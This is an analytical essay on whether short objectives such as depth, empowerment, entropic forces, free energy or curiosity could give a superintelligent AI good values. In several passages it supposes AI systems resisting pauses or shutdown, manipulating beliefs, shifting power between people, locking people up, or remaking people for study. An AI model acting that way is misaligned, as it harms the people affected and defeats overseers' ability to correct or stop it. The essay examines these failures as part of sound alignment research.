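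*Complexity and Intelligence* suggests that the laws of physics might take about 500 bits, and that a program that short could generate the entire universe. A program that printed only Earth would have to be much longer, because it would also need to specify where Earth is. If the universe contains every branch of quantum history, as Yudkowsky assumes, finding Earth takes about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms. K(world) is therefore enormous for a machine choosing among futures of the actual Earth, and the rule allows a short objective to have an optimum as complicated as anyone could want.

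### Complicated values with a simple optimum

The rule sets no lower limit on the complexity of the optimum, so complicated values can have a simple optimum. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a hypothetical alien who has all the values of a typical person, plus a desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure. He cares about this far more than everything else. While he can't achieve it, he lives much as people do. If he passed his values to a superintelligent machine, the machine would produce a very simple universe.

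Something similar might be true of people if most of their values are easy to satisfy. Suppose one planet is enough to fully satisfy seventeen values, worth one point each, while an eighteenth yields one point for each planet devoted to it. With a billion planets, a machine that optimized only for the eighteenth value would score a billion points out of a possible billion and sixteen, without needing the rest of V.

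This is probably the most promising route to a short objective, and a proponent could argue that learning is the value that keeps growing. But *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that this works only if total value is the sum of separate values. If discoveries are worth much less when nobody is alive to enjoy them, the objective has to include people as well. It also leaves open whether only a few human values grow with resources. The survey of what Germans would rather not know suggests that people's desire for information has limits.

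### Facts about people

A short objective can have a detailed optimum because the optimum depends on facts about the world, but these may be the wrong facts for picking out human values. For example, the best delivery route depends on where the towns are, not on the colour of their town halls. We can test which facts affect an optimum by changing some of them and seeing whether the optimum changes.

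Suppose people had evolved from solitary animals and found company painful. A good future for them would include far more time alone. But the encryption device would yield the same compression progress as before, so that objective's optimum would not change. An objective whose optimum stays the same when human values change can match those values only by coincidence. A machine rewarded instead for knowledge of the world's hidden state would record different facts about the solitary people, but it would still have no reason to leave them alone.

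Moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, could reply that what makes a future good doesn't depend on human psychology either. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* said that realism fits well with simple values, and cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Another commenter found a narrower gap, 42.5% to 38.2%, among specialists in the foundations of ethics.

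Moral realism does not imply that morality is simple, since moral facts could be as complicated as the facts of biology. If morality is simple but people care about many things it leaves out, a machine that pursued it would override human values, and those values would not follow from the machine's objective.

### What evolution maximised

Evolution is a real case of a short criterion producing complicated values. Natural selection spreads whichever genes leave the most copies, and it produced creatures that love their children, sing and tell jokes. But people don't maximise copies of their genes. Many use contraception, and very few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as they can.

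Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that early brains could not work out that eating fatty food in autumn would help an animal survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection therefore favoured brains that rewarded the animal immediately, by making such food taste good. Over millions of years, animals acquired many such rewards, for eating, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering things. When human ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get these rewards. People now use contraception to enjoy sex without reproducing, and artificial sweeteners to enjoy sweetness without the calories.

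The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. People act on habits and feelings that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not these still help them do so.

Yudkowsky counts curiosity among these feelings. An agent that wanted only to reproduce would not need a separate drive to explore, because it would explore whenever it expected knowledge to help, and it could know that aimless enquiry is sometimes useful. Human curiosity responds to particular features of a problem, and he attributes this to the success of ancestors who enquired in that way. This explanation is plausible but has not been established by experiment. If it is right, curiosity developed alongside friendship and the taste for sugar, and is not the source of either.

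Biologists often describe selection as maximising fitness, and Alan Grafen has worked out mathematically when this is justified. He proved that, under certain assumptions, if every organism behaves as a fitness maximiser would, selection produces no further change. Conversely, if selection produces no further change and no available variant would spread, every organism is behaving that way. These results describe a population that selection has stopped changing. They don't guarantee that a population will reach that state, or that organisms will keep maximising fitness after an invention such as the condom.

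Inheritance can also prevent selection from reaching the best result. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose malaria kills 10% of people with no copy before they have children, and the disease kills everyone with two. It would be best for everyone to have one copy, but on average half the children of such parents would have none or two. If people pair at random, selection settles when about 9% of the copies of the gene in the population are the sickle-cell version, and only about 17% of babies then have exactly one sickle-cell copy.

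Evolution is therefore a good precedent for an origin claim, since a short criterion can lead to rich values, but a poor one for a target claim, because those values are not the criterion's optimum. Yudkowsky thinks that if something powerful maximised reproduction today, it would fill the galaxies with "maximally efficient replicators". People came to value music and friendship through a slow search that made small changes and never finished. A proponent who cites evolution has to explain why a much stronger search, with a different objective, would produce the same values.

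### Running evolution again

Even if a short process generated human values, they could have a high Kolmogorov complexity, contrary to what a proponent might argue, because the process also generated a great deal else. A program that runs the laws of physics produces every species that ever evolves anywhere, and picking out the values of one species on one planet takes more bits.

Arbital accepts that a fairly simple program might pick out complicated values. It could simulate whole evolutionary histories, create a hundred billion intelligent races, and keep one that resembles humanity. Specifying that race by number would take only about 37 bits. But the programmers would not know the number, and to find it they would have to compare each race with people.

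A hundred billion races might also be too few to include one with human values. If each independent yes-or-no detail of human values were present in half the races, one could expect to find a race that matched people on about 37 details, but not on many more. Evolved species may share some details, such as avoiding injury, and those would not count toward the 37. Nobody knows how many other details there are.

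Arbital rules out this method because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of races of thinking beings. Arbital's thesis is therefore that no practical and acceptable method can reliably specify good values with a short objective. This claim is sensible, but weaker than the claim that V has high Kolmogorov complexity.

### Logical depth

Some people have looked for a short objective that rewards a long history directly. The physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of an object as roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from a compressed description. A string of a million ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is the string itself, which the computer only has to copy. A list of answers to a million hard puzzles is deep. Rewarding depth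 therefore avoids treating random noise as interesting.

Delahaye and Vidal base a whole moral theory on this measure in *Universal ethics*. They argue that things with long computational histories have value in themselves, and that we should preserve, increase and promote them. But a warehouse full of puzzle answers would also have a long computational history. A commenter on *Complexity based moral values* compares complexity to consistency. True beliefs are consistent, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. In the same way, people value many complicated things, but complexity isn't why those things are good.

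In 2014 a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, tried to tie depth to people. *Proposal* suggested an objective for an all-powerful machine that would keep human history going. Write u for a description of the universe at some future time, h for a description of humanity now, and D(u/h) for the time needed to compute u when h is already available. The original objective was D(u/h) / D(u). After criticism, the proposer replaced it in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* with

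g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

The original formula rewards a high D(u/h) and the revised one penalises it, although both were supposed to express the same idea. This suggests that the proposer was adjusting the formula to fit a future he already had in mind.

The revised formula gives a high score, g, to futures that are much quicker to compute from humanity, h, than without it. If people carry on with their lives, the quickest way to compute the result is to start from h and work forward. If a machine turns everyone into grey goo, starting from h doesn't speed up the computation, and g is close to zero.

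Unfortunately, h can save time even in futures where people do nothing. One commenter suggested that the machine might put people in stasis pods and do something else. Another suggested that it would apply something like key-stretching to h. Key-stretching protects a password by running it through a scrambling function many thousands of times. Anyone with the password can repeat the process, but everyone else has to find the password first. A machine could scramble h repeatedly and fill the universe with the output, which would be much easier to compute from h than without it.

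The proposer replied that a scrambled output might be effectively random, and therefore shallow, and that covering the universe with copies of it would add little depth. The machine could avoid both problems by expanding h into a single, far longer sequence that no shortcut could produce.

The proposer's own approximations point to a more basic problem. In the discussion of *Proposal*, he estimated that knowing h can't save much more time than computing h takes, so g can't be much higher than D(h). Suppose D(h) is 60 and every future has a total depth of 100.

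| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | g(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on with their lives | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Goo replaces everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People stay frozen while a machine builds patterns elsewhere | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A machine scrambles h over and over | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Three of the four futures tie for the highest score, and only one of them is good. The proposer's estimate for frozen people surrounded by fractal goo matches the third row. On these approximations, the formula makes the machine keep the information in h, or something it can compute only from h, but gives it no reason to let anyone live.

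Another critic asked whether the original objective would rank a future where he stubbed his toe below one where he didn't. The proposer answered that the objective only had to keep humanity in existence. But comparing two nearly identical futures is much easier than making sure that human survival scores higher than every alternative a powerful machine could find. An objective that can't make the easier comparison also can't be tested on a weak machine first, because it would not make anyone's life better.

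### Objectives that refer to people

The formula for g takes one line, but h is supposed to cover human DNA, brains, culture and perhaps all of recorded history. A commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* pointed out that h contains almost everything the objective specifies, so anyone who could write it down might as well tell the machine to preserve h. The proposer answered that h could include everything that might matter, so nobody would have to decide in advance which parts were values. That makes h easier to compile, but g still doesn't distinguish a person's values from their other traits, such as the shape of their ears.

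An objective can be much shorter if it points to people instead of describing them. "Do what people want" takes only a few words because it doesn't list what they want. In the formula for the optimum's complexity, that detail comes from the world, specifically from the people in it. If people had evolved to prefer solitude, the same objective would have a different optimum.

Arbital makes an exception for short objectives that refer to what people want, which it calls "meta". Examples include asking people when instructions are ambiguous, and doing what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The complexity of value is therefore an argument for learning values from people, as Yudkowsky recommended in 2011. Learning them would be sensible even if they were simple. One commenter on Arbital argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as many diamonds as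 possible, we still shouldn't commit irrevocably to one definition of that goal.

A few lines of code can state the objective of predicting the next word, yet a language model trained on that objective with a vast amount of human writing can describe people's tastes and moral opinions in detail. The detail comes from the writing, so a model trained on the writings of a crueller species would describe crueller values just as well. A model that can describe what people value may still not pursue it.

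An objective that takes human values as an input must still specify how a machine should infer those values from people. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to infer them. Labelled examples can also leave gaps. If every happy person in the examples is conscious, a machine can't learn from them that consciousness matters. Arbital raises this concern about data that settle 950 bytes of a specification and leave the other 50 open.

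The designer must also choose which people the objective refers to. An objective that refers to people as they are now preserves their mistakes, while one that refers to people as they will be lets the machine score well by changing them. In the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, someone imagined a hostile AI posting a story online that inspires a reader to adopt the values the AI prefers. Yudkowsky replied that the story is clearly at fault if it deceives the reader. If it doesn't, he would consider the many other arguments the reader might have heard and the people they might have become, and ask whether almost all of those people would reject the result. This test seems reasonable, but someone would still have to decide which arguments and which possible people to count.

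## Empowerment, future options and free energy as the single objective

A machine that doesn't know what people want could still try to leave them able to get it. Several researchers have proposed objectives that score how much an agent could do instead of how much it learns. These objectives don't need a list of human values or a theory about which human actions are mistakes. The best known is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

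### Empowerment on a grid

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, measured in bits. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as a channel capacity, an engineering term for the most information a communication line can carry. The agent's actions go in at one end of the line, and its later observations come out at the other. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the formula for a single step:

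empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the observation that follows, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information the action gives about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions.

If each action has a definite result, the maximum comes from making all distinct results equally likely. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out, N such results give log₂ N bits. Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. In the middle it has five possible results, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three, or about 1.6 bits. The table extends this to longer sequences of moves on a large grid.

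| Moves | Squares reachable from the middle | Empowerment | Squares reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.7 bits | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.9 bits | 21 | 4.4 bits |

Random outcomes don't increase empowerment. A remote control that jumps to a random channel has zero empowerment however many channels there are, because knowing which button was pressed doesn't help predict what will come on. A remote with 100 buttons that each reliably select a different channel gives 6.6 bits. A light switch that does the wrong thing one time in ten gives 0.53 bits instead of 1. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has no reason to sit in front of the noisy television that traps agents rewarded for surprise.

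Researchers have derived some lifelike behaviour from empowerment. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone showed that a controller maximising empowerment would swing a simulated pendulum up and balance it, although nobody had given it that goal. From the top, small pushes lead to very different positions. Being healthy, rich or free similarly tends to give a person more options, which is why empowerment looks like a promising summary of what people want.

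### The most empowering place

An agent making five moves on the grid can choose from 3,125 sequences, but they end on at most 61 squares, because many sequences lead to the same place. If a screen next to the agent lists the last five moves it attempted, every sequence produces a different list, so empowerment rises from 5.9 bits to 11.6. No other world could give this agent more empowerment, since there can't be more distinct results than sequences.

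The screen works just as well in a cell one square wide, where every move runs into a wall, as long as it lists the attempted moves. A machine that maximised a person's empowerment could therefore reach the highest possible score by locking the person up with a device that recorded every attempted movement. This is a typical unforeseen maximum, in which open country scores higher than a corner but a cell with a good recording device scores higher still.

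A designer could exclude the screen from the objective. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in its formula, which selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor covers only the agent's position, the screen adds nothing and the middle of the grid is best again. But then somebody has to decide which parts of the future matter. For a person, a sensor that covered only position would leave out music, friendship and health, and one that covered everything would include the screen again.

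The time horizon and what the agent can see along the way also matter. Klyubin and colleagues imagined an agent that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and looks only at where it ends up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead scores the whole path and lets the person react to each new situation, which is closer to how people use their freedom. The problem of the cell remains, because even someone who can react has no more distinct futures than a perfect recorder can preserve.

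### Empowering people

A capable machine that maximised its own empowerment would be dangerous, because anyone who could switch it off would limit what it could do, and it would have a reason to stop them. Most proposals therefore have the machine maximise human options, either alone or together with its own.

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani suggested that three kinds of empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. The robot would protect a person by maintaining the person's empowerment, since injury and death reduce what someone can do. It would preserve itself by maintaining its own. For obedience, they proposed measuring how much the person's actions influence what later happens to the robot, so that the robot stays responsive to the person. They offered this as a heuristic for robots that work near people,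 and it seems sensible for that purpose, but it isn't a complete account of harm because it misses pain that leaves the victim's abilities intact.

Jacob Cannell went further in a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argued that people with very different aims all need health, resources, knowledge and time, so a machine that didn't know our values could still serve us well by maximising our ability to pursue them. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved something similar about artificial agents, showing that for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open. But "most" here means most of the reward functions one could write down, and human wants are a very unusual sample of those. Even if everyone needs some power, it doesn't follow that the most power is best, because gaining more can use up resources needed for other things.

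Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a small scale in *AvE*. They trained an assistant to increase a person's control over a simulated vehicle instead of guessing where the person wanted to go, and reported success in a user study. True empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they used a stand-in that is easier to compute, which measures how widely the end points spread when the simulation acts at random.

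*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which suits larger problems. It drops the maximum from the formula and measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how that person actually behaves. It then adds this up over time, with later moments counting for less. The paper's assistant did better than earlier methods in a grid world with obstacles, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

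The change has an odd consequence. Suppose a person leaves the house each morning by either the garden door or the street door.

| How often the person picks the garden | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The ordinary measure gives full credit for a street door that the third person never uses. The effective measure gives no credit for either door, so an assistant scored by it would lose nothing on this choice if the garden door jammed. The assistant would also score higher if it made the person less decided. An assistant that talks to people all day has many more ways to do that than one in a grid world.

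Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof needs some strong assumptions. It assumes that the person chooses better options more often than worse ones, and that the rewards people might have are spread evenly over all states of the world, so a person is no more likely to want to be warm and fed than cold and wet. If people's wants really were distributed that way, more control would probably benefit them. The proof also assumes that people can reach any state from any other, which excludes death and all irreversible choices.

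### Whose options count

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built grid worlds where a user and a bystander each walk to a target square, and a new target appears when they reach it. Boxes block the way, and an assistant can move them. The researchers trained the assistant to help the user and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

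The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective did not include the bystander, so the assistant could harm the bystander without aiming to, for example by moving a box into the bystander's way. Even with the same layout, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage.

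The obvious remedy is to count everybody's empowerment, but then the designer needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose one plan gives Ann 10 bits and Bob 1, and another gives them 5 each. The first plan is better if the designer adds the bits, by 11 to 10. The second is better if the designer multiplies them, by 25 to 10, or compares only the lowest scores, by 5 to 1. If the designer adds up options instead of bits, the first plan is better by 1,026 to 64, because 10 bits is 1,024 options, 5 bits is 32 and 1 bit is 2. Choosing a rule means deciding what counts as a "just distribution of goods and evils", which is on Frankena's list, and nothing in the definition of empowerment supports one rule over another.

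*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes these choices openly. It starts with how well each person could attain each of many possible goals, then combines the results over goals, people and time. The robot also needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. This careful design depends on deciding what a fair world looks like before the machine starts maximising.

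Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, studied what a machine with an objective of this type would do by analysing a series of standard situations and training an agent in a grid world. The machine maximises "softly", meaning that it favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one. Many of the resulting incentives are attractive, such as offering people plenty of options without overwhelming them. Others are less attractive, since the machine might manipulate what people believe, refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it, or move power from one person to another.

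A machine that supplies much of people's power would resist a pause because people can do less during it. Heitzig and Potham think it unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. That defence works only for someone who already accepts total human power as the right standard. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent critics to attack the whole approach. They recommend it as a possibly safer alternative to maximising some outside reward, which is a more modest claim than that human values come down to power.

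Elon Musk is better known for proposing curiosity, but he has also spoken in favour of freedom. In an interview released on 1 December 2026, he recalled an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, many years earlier, where somebody suggested that AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. In Huxiu's edited Chinese transcript, he calls this a good idea and adds that people would be free to do as they liked so long as they didn't infringe on others. Giatti, in *Were humans created in God's image?*, identifies the interview as the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet Studios podcast hosted by Liel Leibovitz. The conference may have been the one described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), which took place in San Juan under rules against sharing anyone's remarks without permission. If so, those rules would explain why Musk didn't name the person who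 made the suggestion.

This proposal depends mostly on its condition about other people. If I want to play the trumpet at midnight and my neighbour wants to sleep, counting available actions won't determine which of us is infringing on the other's freedom. People decide that with laws and manners, which draw on many other values.

One could define freedom to include those values. The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* defines it as the extent to which a person can exercise their values. This definition handles the example of the cell and its screen, because hardly anyone values having their twitches recorded. But the machine then needs information about the person's values, and counting options was meant to avoid that.

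### Options that have to be spent

A voucher for any one of 1,000 dinners gives its owner about 10 bits of empowerment, which the owner loses by using it. If the voucher never expires, an owner who maximised empowerment would never use it, and an assistant that maximised its owner's options would have a reason to keep the owner from using it.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment is defined by what an agent can do, not what it does. An agent in the middle of the grid scores 2.3 bits at each step whether or not it moves. If it walks to a café in the corner, it scores 0.7 bits less at each step there, and the coffee adds nothing to U.

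Discounting the future doesn't help, because an unused voucher scores higher than a used one every day. If the voucher expires tonight, the machine becomes indifferent between using it for dinner and letting it lapse. That is an improvement, but a person would prefer the dinner.

Much of what people care about closes off alternatives, and people often want it partly for that reason. Examples include marriage, children, a vow, a career as an oboist and a finished novel. A defender of empowerment can correctly reply that many of these things open more options than they close. Ten years of practising scales takes up many evenings but makes it possible to play many sonatas, and eating dinner keeps someone alive to make other choices. A machine that maximised empowerment over a long horizon would therefore accept eating and practising, but it would still count the concert itself as a loss of options.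 Empowerment also gives no guidance to someone near the end of life, who will soon lose their options whatever they do and would like to use them well.

### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a relative of empowerment in 2013, in a paper called *Causal Entropic Forces*. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards whatever state has the greatest variety of possible futures:

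force = T × the gradient of S(x, τ)

Here x is the present state, S(x, τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from x over the next τ seconds, and T sets the strength of the push. The gradient points in the direction in which S rises fastest.

In their simulations, a particle in a box drifted to the middle, and a cart swung up a hanging pole and balanced it. Two other simulations got more attention. The formula has no term for tools or cooperation, but in one simulation, which they likened to tool use, a disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube that the first could not enter. In the other, two disks in separate compartments worked together to pull an object within reach, which neither could have done alone.

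These results are striking, but the experimenters built each puzzle so that solving it opened up more paths, and the almost empty box left the disk few other options. The experiments with curious agents in video games have the same limitation, because the games' designers had already tied progress to novelty. The force also follows the local gradient of S, so it can stop at a local optimum, and nobody showed that using the tool raised S more than any alternative would have.

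In a larger world, the disk would have better ways to raise path entropy than using a tool. Path entropy counts all variety in the future, whether or not the agent controls it, because the formula doesn't subtract noise as empowerment does. Suppose a door in the box led to a room where a fan blew the disk about at random. The paths through that room would vary far more than any the disk could achieve with a tool, so a disk maximizing path entropy would go there if it could find the door.

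The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the paper in *The New Yorker* in the same year. They complained that its physics was imaginary, since real objects don't move so as to keep their futures open. A real pole on a cart, for example, falls over. They also argued that an ape swaps a cucumber for a grape because it likes grapes, not because it is trying to widen its range of futures. The first complaint matters little to someone who wants an objective for a machine, because an engineer can program a machine to follow an imaginary force. The second does matter, because the grape is another option worth having only if somebody eats it.

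### Maximum occupancy

Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) have a better answer to the problem of the voucher. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, they propose that agents try to use their options, by moving through as wide a range of actions and situations as they can. The score is

U = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [α H(action) + β H(next state)]

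H is entropy, so the first term is high when the agent varies what it does, and the second is high when the results vary. The designer chooses the weights α and β, and γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. An agent that dies can't vary anything again, so it has a reason to stay alive even though survival isn't in the formula.

In simulations, an agent with a limited store of energy roamed all over a four-room house and went back for food often enough not to starve. A mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food lured the cat one way around an obstacle and then the other, while a mouse rewarded only for surviving settled into a single routine. A cart with a pole swung the pole through many different angles without crashing. An empowerment maximiser with the same cart held the pole almost still, because it has the most options when the pole is upright, and using them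 would mean leaving that position.

These agents do eat the dinner, and order something different next time, but they don't prefer good dinners to bad ones. In the simplest case, β is zero and the agent has the same number of actions available everywhere. All places where it can't die are then equally good, and the optimum is to act completely at random there forever. If some places offer more actions, the agent goes to those. A wall of 1,000 buttons that do nothing is worth about 10 bits a step, against 2.3 for walking about on the grid. Making β positive gives weight to the results of actions, but it also brings back the noisy-television problem, since random results have high entropy.

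The roaming and teasing were optimal, or nearly so, in the worlds where they appeared. This is an advantage over the entropic disks, since Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the best policy from the formula and then compute it. But that policy is optimal for a particular environment, a house that has food and no wall of buttons.

Variety is also a poor guide to how to treat people. A parent who always feeds a hungry child has zero entropy at that moment, while one who is equally likely to feed, ignore or scold the child has 1.6 bits. The second parent scores higher unless the scolding reduces what the parent can do later. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a kind of altruism in which an agent could open a fence for a pet. The agent did so when its objective gave enough weight to the variety of the pet's movements, but the designers again chose that weight.

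### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from what looks like the opposite idea. According to his free-energy principle, living things act to avoid surprise. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, so it keeps down a related quantity:

free energy = surprise + the error in the organism's beliefs about what caused its observations

The error is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can lower free energy by correcting its beliefs or by acting so that its observations match its expectations. Friston and others have used the principle to model perception, movement and learning.

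Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the organism expects, and evolution has built animals to expect food, warmth, company and light. A dark room would suit only a creature that had evolved to live in one. A person in a dark room soon gets hungry, which is a surprising state for a body that expects to be well fed.

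Minimizing surprise can favor staying in the dark even for an animal that hardly ever expects to be there. Suppose an animal expects to spend 1% of its time in the dark and the other 99% among 1,000 lively scenes, all equally likely. Darkness carries 6.6 bits of surprise, while each scene has a probability of about 0.1% and so carries 10 bits.

Later versions of the theory avoid this by having the agent favor plans with lower scores. A plan's score is its expected surprise, measured against the observations the agent prefers, minus the information gain it offers.

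| Where the animal goes | Expected surprise | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Lively scenes, each revealing something different about the world | 9.98 | 9.97 | 0.01 |
| Lively scenes that are only random flicker | 9.98 | 0 | 9.98 |

The animal now leaves the dark room for the real scenes and avoids the flicker, as we would want, but information gain alone didn't produce this result. If the animal had expected darkness 99.99% of the time, the dark room would score about 0.0001 and the lively scenes about 13.3, so it would stay in the dark room. The animal's expectations determine its choice, and in this theory such expectations act as preferences. Saying that a fish expects to be wet, for example, is a way of saying that it needs to be wet.

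This makes free energy very flexible. It can handle the dinner voucher, because an agent that expects to eat dinner will go and eat it. It can also include other people, if the agent's built-in expectations include those people doing well. Likewise, an agent that expected an empty planet would work to bring one about. Almost any pattern of observations is optimal under some set of expectations, much as an objective can be written to reward whatever an agent happened to do. The formula is short, but, as with predictive processing, the list of expectations would have to contain most of what people value.

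*Active Inference* (2026) connects free energy with empowerment. It distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, and finds that the believed control increases as an agent that minimises free energy explores. It concludes that empowerment doesn't need to be added as a separate goal. However, the finding shows only that minimising free energy contributes to empowerment, since exploring raises the agent's estimate of its control without necessarily maximising it. The same work also notes that pursuing an objective or having particular preferences narrows the range of actions open to an agent and so reduces its empowerment, which means that an agent with preferences is less empowered by this measure than one without them.

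## Whether a curious AI would keep people alive and free

A designer who uses empowerment has to tell the machine whose options to protect, so the objective includes people. In Elon Musk's best-known proposal for making AI safe, the machine's only goal is to understand the universe. He expects it to look after people anyway, because it would find them interesting.

### Musk's argument

Musk proposed building a curious AI in July 2023, soon after launching xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" to a superintelligence, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting. He preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

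He gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk reasoned that nobody can do that without existing and being curious. He concluded that a curious AI would want intelligence to spread and would want to see where humanity goes next. He said he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is a lot of rocks.

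In August 2026 Musk made the same case to his biographer Walter Isaacson, who released the interview on his podcast that October. Isaacson had started the podcast to press the builders of AI on its dangers, according to *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026). In Huxiu's edited Chinese transcript, Musk predicts that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. In another Chinese report, 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, he predicts that the AI would protect people to see what they become, which is closer to what he told Patel.

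The argument has four steps:

1. The AI's overriding aim is to satisfy its curiosity, or to find the truth.
2. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.
3. So the AI will keep people alive.
4. It will also let them flourish.

Curiosity differs from truth-seeking more than Musk suggests when he treats them as nearly the same thing, because a mind that cared only about being right could do well by forming very few beliefs, while a curious mind has to find things out. Patel also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists were rigorous about physics, and nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system may not believe in it. That is true of some, but their honesty about physics didn't stop them from building weapons for the regime.

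### People, rocks and everything else

Step 2 compares two options, people and no people. Step 3 is about what the AI will do, which depends on all its options, including other uses for the resources that keep people alive. Patel raised this problem when Musk said that people are more interesting than rocks, since people may still be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

Musk gave a good reason for a curious AI to keep people alive. He said that by eliminating humanity, the AI would get very few extra robots, all much alike, and would lose the information associated with people. He seems to be right that it would gain little. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave Earth alone and lose less than a billionth of its energy. People could be less interesting than other things in the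 universe and still be worth keeping, as long as they taught the AI more than it could learn by using that energy elsewhere, which might not be much.

The answer works less well for an AI that has not yet left Earth, because Earth then supplies nearly everything it can reach. The extra robots could also differ from one another. Patel suggested that the AI could build a million varieties and give them their own star systems, though he accepted that it might also keep people on Earth.

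A more serious problem is that the AI has options besides keeping eight billion free people or none. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give the example of an AI that loves symmetry. It could rearrange people's atoms into things far more symmetrical than a person, or into better wheel factories, so the symmetry of human bodies and the many wheels people manufacture wouldn't be good reasons for it to keep people. Even if people scored very highly on some odd notion of symmetry it had, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person than to keep everyone else.

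An AI that valued symmetry would be an easier case than a curious one, because people are obviously not the most symmetrical things one could make, but they may well be among the most complicated. The blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) whether leaving society intact is an efficient way for a curious AI to study it. The AI could instead dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations of people in contrived situations. It might also decide, after a thousand years of human flourishing, to study intelligent lizards instead.

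By a rough calculation, a curious AI might need only a small fraction of humanity. If its goal is to learn how common a trait is, each doubling of its sample adds about half a bit, as when estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Eight billion people are about ten doublings more than eight million, so the other 99.9% of humanity would add only about 5 bits per trait. An AI whose goal is to learn each person's history would gain far more from them, but it would also count random digits as knowledge.

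### Alive, well and free

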